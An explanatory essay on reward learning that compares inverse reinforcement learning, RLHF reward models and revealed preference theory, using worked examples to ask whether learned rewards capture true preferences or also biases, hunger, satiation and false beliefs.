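# What Learned Reward Functions Encode: Preferences, Biases, Visceral States, Satiation and Beliefs

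## Rewards, choices and the states of mind behind them

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation, action or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. In chess, a simple reward function gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Engineers can use such a rule to train a program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions, receives the numbers and shifts towards the actions that lead to higher ones. But few of the things people want come with such a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward function would have to score each state of the egg using the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one that does.

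Reward learning avoids the problem by inferring a reward function from what people (or animals) do, the comparisons they make or the ratings they give. The inferred function is called the learned reward. Researchers usually describe it as a model of the person's preferences. This description is convenient but disputed, because a choice depends on much besides the chooser's preferences.

### Learning from actions

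Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from rewards, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) stated the problem as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. They suggested that a machine could use IRL to learn a skill by inferring an expert's goals, and that a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system is optimising.

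Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, explain the set-up with an expert driver. The researcher starts with the states the car can be in (its position and orientation), the actions open to the driver (the control signals), and the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. To these the researcher adds a record of what the driver did. Only the reward function is missing. For each candidate *R*, the researcher works out how somebody who cared about *R* would drive, and then how probable that makes the recorded actions. In the Bayesian version,

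$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

where *P(R)* is how plausible the candidate was before anyone looked at the record, and the product runs over each action *a* that the driver took in each state *s*.

Most actions, such as a driver's braking, matter for what they lead to. Explaining an action therefore requires adding its immediate reward to the expected reward of everything that follows, usually discounted for delay. That sum depends on what the driver expects to follow, and researchers commonly assume that these expectations are correct.

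Economists had for years been solving a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. The team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

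### Learning from comparisons

Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, even though nobody can demonstrate one in a simulated robot's body. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the robot using human judgments. A person watched two video clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. The researchers left out pairs that couldn't be compared. One neural network learned to score clips in a way that explained the person's judgments. Another learned to act so as to score highly, and the person judged new clips of its behaviour. The backflip took about an hour of human time.

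The scoring network is what researchers now call a reward model. AI companies train chatbots with the same idea, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, a labeller reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The reward model is itself a language model with a small extra part that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

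$$-\ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model's training loss falls as the score of the chosen answer rises above the score of the rejected one. Some labellers use an eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers have tended to reduce each rating to A or B before training.

People make these judgements on the job, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity among the things that shape them. It also points out that a labeller may reward an answer for its confidence even when it is wrong. The judgements normally come from more than one person. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many raters yields a single score that depends partly on how the developers sampled the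 comparisons and on the statistical model they fitted to them, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

Lambert remarks that people treat IRL and reward modelling as separate subjects, although the two share a high-level problem. They also rely on the same assumption about how people choose.

### The Boltzmann formula

To infer a person's reward function from their choices, a researcher needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how the two are linked. People who face the same choice twice often choose differently, and no reward function makes both choices strictly best. The simplest choice model, in which people always take the best option, therefore can't account for their behavior.

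Boltzmann rationality is the standard repair. Better options get chosen more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta r(b)}}$$

Here *r(a)* is the reward of option *a*, the sum runs over all the options on offer, and β is the rationality parameter. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, spell out its two extremes. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person picks the best option every time. (Where actions have later consequences, the total described above, reward now plus reward to come, takes the place of *r*.)

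With only two options the formula simplifies to

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a) - r(b)\,]\big)$$

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952 and which provides the training rule for reward models. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. They also adjusted the model to assume that raters answer at random one time in ten, because raters make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the right answer is.

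Economists call the formula a logit model and derive it differently. In Rawat and Rust's version, people always choose the best option, but the observer can't see part of what makes each option appealing on the day. If this hidden part follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, so the same equation describes both people who make random errors and people who always choose the best option.

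Only the differences between rewards affect the probabilities in the formula. Adding 10 to every option's reward changes no probability, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The size of the differences can't be determined separately from β, because halving every reward and doubling β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix β at 1 and let the scale of the rewards vary.

Solving for the difference in reward gives

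$$r(a) - r(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Suppose someone chooses between a doughnut and a salad every day and picks the doughnut 75 per cent of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1. With β = 1, the doughnut's reward exceeds the salad's by ln 3, about 1.1. With β = 2, the same choices would imply a gap of about 0.55.

### One gap, five causes

Suppose five people each take the doughnut three times in four, each for a different reason. The appeal figures in the table are invented and use the scale where β = 1. The last column shows how often each person would take the doughnut if the cause went away.

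| Why the doughnut wins | Appeal of doughnut | Appeal of salad | Gap | Doughnut share without the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste: this person simply likes doughnuts more | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 75% (nothing to take away) |
| Hunger, which adds 1.1 to the doughnut | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 50% |
| A salad an hour ago, which takes 2.0 off another one | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 29% |
| A false belief that the salad is stale; a fresh one would rate 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 29% |
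| Weakness before a near temptation | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 25% |

The last row uses a common model of temptation, described by Evans and colleagues, in which a person divides the reward of an outcome by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose *k* is 1 and the delay is measured in hours. The doughnut's reward of 2.2 is immediate, so it isn't discounted. The salad's reward of 3.3 comes two hours later, in a better afternoon, so at the time of choosing it counts for only 3.3 ÷ 3 = 1.1. The salad is therefore behind by 1.1, but without discounting it would be ahead by 1.1.

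The formula gives 1.1 for each of these five records. It has only one term per option, *r*, so taste, hunger, the earlier salad, the false belief and the temptation all go into that term. This does no harm when predicting tomorrow's lunch under the same conditions, since 1.1 is right for all five people. It matters when someone uses the number after conditions have changed, or to judge what these people would want to eat. In four of the five cases, the doughnut's lead disappears or reverses once its cause is gone.

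A researcher who recorded when each person had last eaten could fit one gap for lunches when people were hungry and another for the rest, and would predict both well. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the gap when people were hungry is a *preference*.

### Six words and their borders

A preference is a person's comparative ranking of options, such as tea over coffee, though what else it takes to count as a preference is disputed. A value is a lasting standard that a person endorses and uses to judge options, including their own wants. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. This person wants to smoke but values being free of cigarettes. Engineers use "value" to mean a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert complains that writers on human feedback often don't distinguish the two senses. A belief is what a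 person takes to be true about the world, including what an option will lead to. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's cases, a person sets out for a café that has already closed. An observer who assumed the person knew it was closed would conclude that the person likes walks.

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to make choices that don't best serve one's own goals. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, and then reverses that second choice when the thirtieth day comes. A visceral state is a temporary bodily or emotional condition, such as hunger, pain, craving or anger, that changes how options appeal to a person. For example, someone who is angry might send a message they would have deleted the next morning. Satiation is a drop in an option's appeal because the person has recently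 had it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who has just eaten breakfast and does not want an AI assistant to serve another.

These definitions can be hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues call it debatable whether the person's reward changes at all after breakfast, and they trace the wider question of whether passing conditions alter a person's tastes to economists writing in the 1950s. Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. Someone who wants an umbrella only because rain is forecast has a preference that would disappear if the forecast did, and theorists disagree over whether to treat such derived preferences like fundamental ones. Impatience can be interpreted as a bias or as a preference for having things soon. Even deciding what counts as a choice, which is the first step, can be contentious.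 Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex, and they ask whether the blow is any evidence of what the pilot values.

### The question and four answers

Researchers disagree about whether a reward function inferred from people's behaviour or ratings contains only their settled preferences, or also their biases, hunger and cravings, satiation, and true and false beliefs. One view is that a learned reward is a noisy record of preferences, because people's choices are the best evidence of what they want and the rest averages out as noise. Evans and colleagues think that biases and false beliefs distort the inference, but that a researcher who models them explicitly can recover the underlying preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that a reward learned with today's methods describes the person's whole cognitive state, meaning everything inside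 a person at a given time that affects how they evaluate an option. The most sceptical view is that there is often no settled preference to learn. Lambert reports a strong form of this view from some behavioural economists.

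## The view that a learned reward is a noisy record of preferences

Most reward learning relies on the first of these views, and its fullest defence comes from economics. In the 1930s economists explained what people buy by their preferences or "utility", but many worried that nobody could measure either. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists define preference by choice and stop referring to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his plan to "start anew" and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

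### Preference as a pattern in choice

The plan became known as revealed preference theory, and Beck (2024) recounts its history in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Samuelson looked for consistency conditions that anyone could check against a shopper's purchases. For example, someone who buys *a* when *b* is affordable shouldn't buy *b* on another day when *a* is affordable. In 1950 Houthakker added further conditions and showed that shoppers who meet them all behave as if they were maximising a utility function. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite set of choices. Economists had set out to get rid of utility but ended up with a way to compute it from behaviour, which is close to what IRL does.

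Defenders of the theory think the computed function describes only the choices, not anything behind them. In a 2008 essay called "The Case for Mindless Economics", the economists Gul and Pesendorfer wrote that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Hausman (2011) quotes that sentence in *Revealed-Preference Theory* in order to reject it. Gul and Pesendorfer think psychology may inspire an economist's hypotheses but has no place in the model.

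Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a more modest reason for leaving the mind out. People choose from habit, impulse or a sense of obligation, or after long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. An economist who makes no assumptions about them can use the same mathematics for all these choices, and for those of rats and pigeons, as long as the choosers respond consistently to what they notice about their options. One of Thoma's examples is a person who drinks coffee on Monday for the taste and tea on Tuesday to stay calm for an important meeting. To treat these choices as consistent, the economist has to distinguish coffee on a day with a meeting from coffee on a day without one. Hardly anyone forms an attitude to "coffee on a day without a meeting" before drinking it. Thoma concludes that a ranking of such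 detailed options summarises behaviour, not a state of mind.

On this view, the five doughnut eaters have the same preference at lunch because they choose the doughnut equally often, and there is nothing hidden behind their choices to recover. If the hungry one would choose differently after a meal, that is another fact about choices, which the economist can record as a preference between a doughnut when full and a salad when full.

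Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, reach a related position from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They argue that because a single reward number means nothing by itself, reward numbers get their meaning from the preference ordering they represent. This supports the word "preference" only in a thin sense, in which any consistent ranking qualifies, including one that a person has only when hungry.

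### Weak preferences and noisy choices

Samuelson's conditions rule out a person who picks the doughnut on three days out of four, but random utility models allow for one. They give each option an underlying utility, which the person perceives "in a perturbed way" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Under these models, an annotator who picks answer A over answer B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues criticise current practice in *Position* (2026), but they agree that this interpretation is often right and that training on such a preference can be defensible.

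This theory differs from Gul and Pesendorfer's, although people often confuse the two. If preferences are choices, then choices can't be a noisy record of them. Calling choices noisy assumes an underlying ranking that people sometimes get wrong and that an observer can't see directly. A strict defender of revealed preference could reply that the 75 per cent choice rate is itself the preference. But then a machine that always served the preferred option would depart from the preference, and engineers usually want machines that make fewer mistakes than the people who train them.

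An observer can estimate the underlying ranking by averaging over many choices. If the doughnut is chosen 75 per cent of the time in 100 choices, the observer can estimate its lead at 1.1, give or take about 0.46. With 10,000 choices at the same rate, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.05. This works only if the ranking stays the same throughout, as the economists Stigler and Becker argued that tastes do.

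### Every kind of feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended the model from comparisons to nearly everything people do around a robot. The extended model needs the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a "grounding function" that translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because a reward function can score a robot's path across a room but not a sentence or a button press. The Boltzmann formula then applies as before, with the sum taken over everything the person could have done and each option scored by the average reward of the robot behaviour it translates to.

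| What the person does | What else the person could have done | What the act stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | Picked the other | The behaviour in the clip |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | The path so far, then standing still |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | Any path that stays off the rug |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | The behaviour the person had expected |
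| Leaves a carpet pristine | Walked on it | A past in which people went round it |

Suppose a robot is heading for a vase and its owner switches it off. Stopping is worth 0 to the owner, and carrying on is worth −3 if the owner cares about the vase and 1 if not. With β = 1, an owner who cares would switch the robot off 95 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 27 per cent of the time. If the robot began with even odds that the owner cares, it should now put the chance at 78 per cent.

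Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for using the exponential formula. Consider a person who settles for choices that, on average, fall short of the best option by no more than a fixed amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy of these, so using it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the size of the shortfall. This is a good argument for a researcher who knows roughly how well people choose but nothing about how they go wrong. It no longer supports the formula once the researcher learns that people's mistakes follow a pattern.

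A robot can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided that the pieces of feedback are independent of one another given the reward. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may be mistaken about which options the person had in mind. With a bad enough model of the person, they add, it could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

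### The case from prediction

Defenders of the noisy-record view can point out that the exponential formula predicts choices, and that it still works when people don't quite fit it. They don't have to show that anyone's mind contains the formula.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested the second claim in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave people a known reward function to pursue and used the results to estimate β, the rationality parameter. They then used that estimate to infer other reward functions from the same people's feedback. In simulations and in a study with real participants, the fitted β led to better inferences than the usual default of 1, even when the simulated people had systematic biases.

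Overestimating β did the most harm. If the better of two options has a reward 1 higher than the other, the formula gives a 27 per cent probability of picking the worse one at β = 1, but only 0.7 per cent at β = 5, so at the higher value a single mistake counts heavily against the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side. A low β limits the damage by giving less weight to a biased person's feedback, but it doesn't identify the direction of the bias.

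Defenders can also enrich the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as the best case for the standard view: researchers can already give each annotator and each item its own terms. A simple version for comparing two answers is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[\,r(a)-r(b)\,] + \delta_j\big)$$

where β<sub>j</sub> measures how reliable rater *j* is and δ<sub>j</sub> is the rater's lean towards whichever answer appears on the left, here *a*. More terms can allow for prompts that everyone finds difficult. Whenever a critic discovers a new regularity in people's mistakes, the defender can add a term for it and keep the rest of the model.

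### Hausman's objection

The best-known objection to revealed preference theory is that a choice alone doesn't reveal a preference, because preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Beck explains this with Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it to be avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what Sam chooses to eat next.

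Hausman adds that economists already work this way, even if some of them describe their method differently. The preferences in their models are subjective states that determine choices only together with beliefs. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) had earlier called for economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference, arguing that its defenders had turned a reasonable wish for testable theories into a ban on mentioning anything unobservable. Other sciences have no such ban. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* compares beliefs and preferences to electrons, which physicists treat as real although nobody can see them.

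Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes the point about beliefs but keeps the theory. The economist must describe the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs about them and includes any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. Under that description, Sam chose "a spoonful of avocado cream", so the choice isn't puzzling. Preference is still a pattern in choices among options as the chooser sees them.

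Beck doubts that Thoma's rule keeps motives out. Sam believes many things about the cream, such as that it is green and that it is in a bowl, and the rule retains only the beliefs that affect what Sam does. According to Beck, those beliefs affect what Sam does because Sam's motives respond to them, so the economist is still using information about motives without calling it that. Thoma could fairly reply that an economist can find out which features matter by varying them and watching what people choose, without a theory of why they matter.

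The concession about beliefs is a bigger problem for reward learning. A recording of Sam's lunch shows the wasabi but not Sam's belief that it was avocado cream. Engineers who infer rewards from actions usually describe the options by what is physically there and assume that people's expectations are correct. Thoma's defence preserves the definition of preference, but it doesn't support that practice.

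Beck also returns to the coffee drinker. Suppose an economist has watched this person only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation, but it fails on the first morning with a meeting. Beck concludes that a utility function should be a claim about whatever produces the choices, because that claim can be false even while it fits the data. This also bears on the common complaint that a preference can't explain a choice if it is nothing more than the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the complaint assumes the wrong account of explanation, and that a theory can explain by bringing many cases under one pattern. But the pattern the economist found in the coffee drinker's choices was wrong, because it left out the effect of meetings.

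### People who are not Boltzmann distributions

Hausman's objection would apply even to people who never made a mistake. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to how the standard model describes mistakes. They argue that models of human feedback need to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice can only judge someone else's attempt. A doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn during a session, and their energy and motivation may change.

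Lindner and El-Assady's paper is a call for research and contains no experiment, and the richer noise models can address some of its complaints. Giving each rater a separate β covers much of the difference between experts and novices, and a β that falls during a session could represent tiredness. They accept that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make it harder. They also found little existing work to build on. The B-Pref benchmark, which tests learning methods on simulated raters who make systematic or short-sighted mistakes, used neither human data nor the research literature on cognitive biases.

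*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) uses the argument from prediction against the standard model. If the Boltzmann formula can't explain what people do when the reward is known, researchers can't use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. The paper proposes an alternative that allows for systematic mistakes and adapts to a particular person over a short episode, and this predicted human behaviour better than the standard formula did. The paper argues that the alternative should improve reward learning too, but leaves that for later work.

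### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Random errors average out because they push choices in different directions on different occasions, but averaging preserves a systematic error, which pushes the same way every time.

Suppose raters compare a careful answer with a confident answer that contains a mistake. On reflection, they would all give the careful answer a lead of 0.5, on the scale where β = 1. If their only errors were random, they would pick it 62 per cent of the time. But if the confident tone adds 0.8 to the other answer's appeal for every rater, the careful answer falls behind by 0.3, and raters pick it only 43 per cent of the time. The table gives the range in which the estimated lead will fall about 95 per cent of the time.

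| Number of comparisons | Random error only | Random error plus the pull of tone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.7 to 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | −0.34 to −0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.496 to 0.504 | −0.304 to −0.296 |

With 100 comparisons, the developers might still suspect that the careful answer is better, but with a million they will be almost certain that it is worse. The model will also predict the raters' next choices very well, so checking its predictions won't expose the problem.

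An extra term can remove some errors of this kind. Suppose the raters are not swayed by tone but have a bias of 0.4 towards whichever answer is on the left. They pick the careful answer 71 per cent of the time when it is on the left, a lead of 0.9, and 52 per cent of the time when it is on the right, a lead of 0.1. If the developers show it on each side equally often, they can estimate the bias and recover the correct lead of 0.5, halfway between 0.9 and 0.1.

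Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that extra terms can account for every answer. They argue that some answers contain no information about a rater's values and others do only as long as the wording stays the same, so treating both as noisier versions of a good answer hides the difference. The inconsistencies they measured also tend to go in one direction, which a standard noise model handles badly.

Developers could apply the same method to tone by rewriting each answer in a confident and a hesitant version. They would find that confidence is worth 0.8 to these raters. They would then have to decide whether to subtract it, because some people want a confident adviser, whereas nobody thinks an answer is better for being on the left of the screen.

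## The view that preferences can be recovered by modelling biases and false beliefs

Subtracting the effect of a confident tone on ratings treats that effect as an error that hides what the raters want. Evans and colleagues propose taking the same approach to behaviour in general. They model how a person's beliefs and planning turn wants into choices, then infer the wants from the choices.

### A doughnut shop on the way to lunch

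Their main example is Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café and ends up in a doughnut shop. Suppose she values a doughnut at 6 and the café meal at 10, and divides each reward by 1 plus the delay in minutes. On some days she orders by phone before leaving home, when the doughnut is three minutes away and the café meal five. On other days she decides at the door of the doughnut shop, with the café still two minutes away.

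| Where Alice decides | Doughnut | Café meal | How often she picks the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, by phone | 6 ÷ (1 + 3) = 1.5 | 10 ÷ (1 + 5) = 1.67 | 54% |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 6 ÷ (1 + 0) = 6 | 10 ÷ (1 + 2) = 3.33 | 6.5% |

The last column uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Alice tends to choose the café when she decides at home and nearly always chooses the doughnut when she decides at the door, although how much she likes each meal doesn't change. A learner without a model of discounting assumes that a single difference in reward explains all her choices. If it sees equal numbers of days with each kind of decision, it finds that she picks the café 30 per cent of the time and infers that the doughnut's reward is higher by about 0.83.

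A learner that knows how Alice discounts can do better. Let *D* be the doughnut's reward and *C* the café meal's. Her choice rates give the gap between the discounted rewards in each place:

$$\frac{C}{6}-\frac{D}{4}=0.167,\qquad \frac{C}{3}-D=-2.667$$

Only *D* = 6 and *C* = 10 satisfy both equations, so this learner recovers the rewards and ranks the café first.

It does need the right discount rate. If the learner assumes that Alice divides each reward by 1 plus twice the delay, rewards of about 4.4 and 8.8 fit the same choice rates exactly. Watching her decide somewhere else would help distinguish the two accounts. One minute before the shop, the correct account predicts that she would choose the café 38 per cent of the time, and the steeper one predicts 45 per cent.

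### Planners who foresee temptation and planners who don't

On a day without a phone order, Alice's route depends on whether she sees the temptation coming. Evans and colleagues model two types of planner. A naive planner assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she weighs them now, so Alice walks towards the café fully expecting to eat there. A sophisticated planner predicts her later choices correctly. Both types choose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, using this estimate of what an action is worth:

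$$EU_{s,d}[a] \;=\; \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,EU_{s',\,d+1}[a']\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the person's position, *a* is the action, *U* is its reward, and *d* is how many steps ahead of the present the planner is looking. The second term is the expected value of what follows, starting from the next position *s′* and action *a′*. When either type makes a choice, *d* is 0. The two types differ only in how they predict *a′*. The naive planner predicts it using a delay of *d* + 1, while the sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, because the doughnut will be immediate for the later self at the shop door.

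Beth has the same tastes as Alice but is sophisticated. Suppose a side street avoids the doughnut shop and gets her from home to the café in five and a half minutes. The café meal is then worth 10 ÷ 6.5 = 1.54 to her as she sets out, slightly more than the doughnut's 1.5, so she is more likely to take the side street. If that route took six minutes, the café meal would be worth only 1.43, and she would be more likely to go straight to the doughnut shop. An onlooker could easily conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

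A similar change lets the model represent false beliefs. The planner no longer knows the true state of the world, such as which restaurants are open. She assigns a probability to each possibility, updates these probabilities as she sees more, and uses them to calculate the expected value of each action.

### Running the model backwards

The model defines a planner by her beliefs, the reward of each restaurant, her type, her discount rate and how noisily she chooses. Evans and colleagues infer which combinations of these best explain an observed route. They use the same inference as in ordinary Bayesian IRL, but treat the biases and beliefs as unknowns alongside the rewards.

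The answer is often a set of linked possibilities. From Alice's walk, the model infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the café's reward must be higher than the doughnut's, "but not too much higher", or she wouldn't have given in. Beth's detour takes her past a noodle shop. If the shop is closed, another possible explanation is that she didn't know this and wanted noodles, in which case they must be worth a lot to her. If she did know, the detour gives no information about how much she likes them.

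In a further test, the same person ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The model assigned a 59 per cent probability to the person preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these answers with human judgments, because the diners are figures on a grid and have no true preferences to check against. In the first experiment, 120 people who had seen the diner choose the café in earlier episodes rated explanations of a new route. They rated giving in to temptation highest or, for Beth's route, avoiding it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three most probable explanations were the same as theirs. In the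 third, 50 people saw the diner who had eaten doughnuts twice and at the café once, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café.

That last figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it doesn't establish that most people would judge the café to be preferred, but it does show that about half of the subjects considered more than the number of meals. The agreement between model and subjects is evidence only that the model infers preferences the way onlookers do, and onlookers can be wrong about each other's preferences. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

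### When irrational people are easier to read

Hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs are two entries in a long list. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a way to generate many more from one equation. The Bellman equation defines the value *V* of being in a situation as the reward of the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, averaged over the possible results:

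$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here γ is the discount applied to each further step. A rational planner follows this equation, and changing one part of it produces a planner with a particular bias.

| Part of the equation | What Chan and colleagues change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions become only more likely | Random error |
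| Chances of each result | Good results count as more probable | Optimism |
| Chances of each result | The likeliest result counts as near certain | Illusion of control |
| Reward | Large amounts shrink, and losses can loom larger than gains | Prospect bias |
| Sum of present and future | Only the peak reward counts | Neglect of duration |
| Discount | Rewards beyond a few steps drop out | Myopia |

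Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias at several strengths in small artificial worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions. A learner that knew the exact bias then inferred the reward from the person's actions. Given enough data, the learner did better with a biased person than with a rational one for at least one strength of every bias except prospect bias. Chan and colleagues had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

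Alice's lunches show how this can happen. Suppose she makes no random errors and the learner knows that the doughnut is worth 6 to her. The learner can infer that the café meal is worth more than 9 to her because she orders it from home, and less than 18 because she gives in to the doughnut at the shop door. Someone with the same tastes who didn't discount would choose the café in both places, and the learner could conclude only that the meal is worth more than 6. Random error can be informative for a similar reason. A person who always picks the better option reveals which one it is but not by how much. With Boltzmann choices, a person picks the better option more often when the gap in value is larger, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often they choose each option.

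Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where a driver with one of four reward functions had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged. This gave the learner about as much information as narrowing four candidates down to two.

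These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When the learner wrongly treated a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser, it could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice, and so did a learner that confused two forms of myopia.

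All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that scoring a learner on real people would require knowing their true reward functions, and that inferring these from behaviour or from what people said would already require the correct model of the biases. The simulations therefore show how much a correct model would help, but not how to get one. An impossibility theorem rules out getting one from behaviour alone, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) had reported only a very limited benefit from trying to learn biases from data.

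### Adjusting the rationality level

A less demanding approach is to keep the Boltzmann formula and adjust β, as Ghosal and colleagues did in 2022. Their fitted β helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared only about the peak of an experience, but it did no better than the default of 1 with optimists. The best β for an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on one task didn't carry over to the next. Even where fitting helped, the results were often much worse than those of a learner with the true model of the bias.

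Ghosal and colleagues' study of real people had only seven participants. They also concede that their way of fitting β assumes that one can "incept" a known reward function into someone's head. This is feasible in a navigation game but much harder when trying to learn what somebody wants from life.

Researchers have since moved from one β per person or type of feedback to one for each judgment. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model how likely it is that a given comparison reflects a cognitive bias. If its estimate is *D*, the comparison gets

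$$\beta = \sigma\big(m\,(t-D)\big)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Boltzmann formula for two options, *t* is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *m* sets how sharply it falls. A label that looks biased therefore has little influence on the reward model.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that tend to trigger 29 biases. A well-known example describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more probable than the first. For each training question, they simulated three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct answer. A language model trained with a fixed β then answered correctly about 1.7 per cent of the time, whichever value of β they used. With β set separately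 for each label, it answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training.

A fixed β couldn't have worked here, because it scales all four labels alike, so the three biased labels still outvote the correct one. For the correct label to win, each biased label must count for less than a third as much. The method therefore depends on the judge's ability to recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing.

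These questions have correct answers, but a reader's liking for confident prose can't be checked against one. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people have true preferences behind the ones they express, and that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They defend their approach by saying that they reinterpret feedback only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

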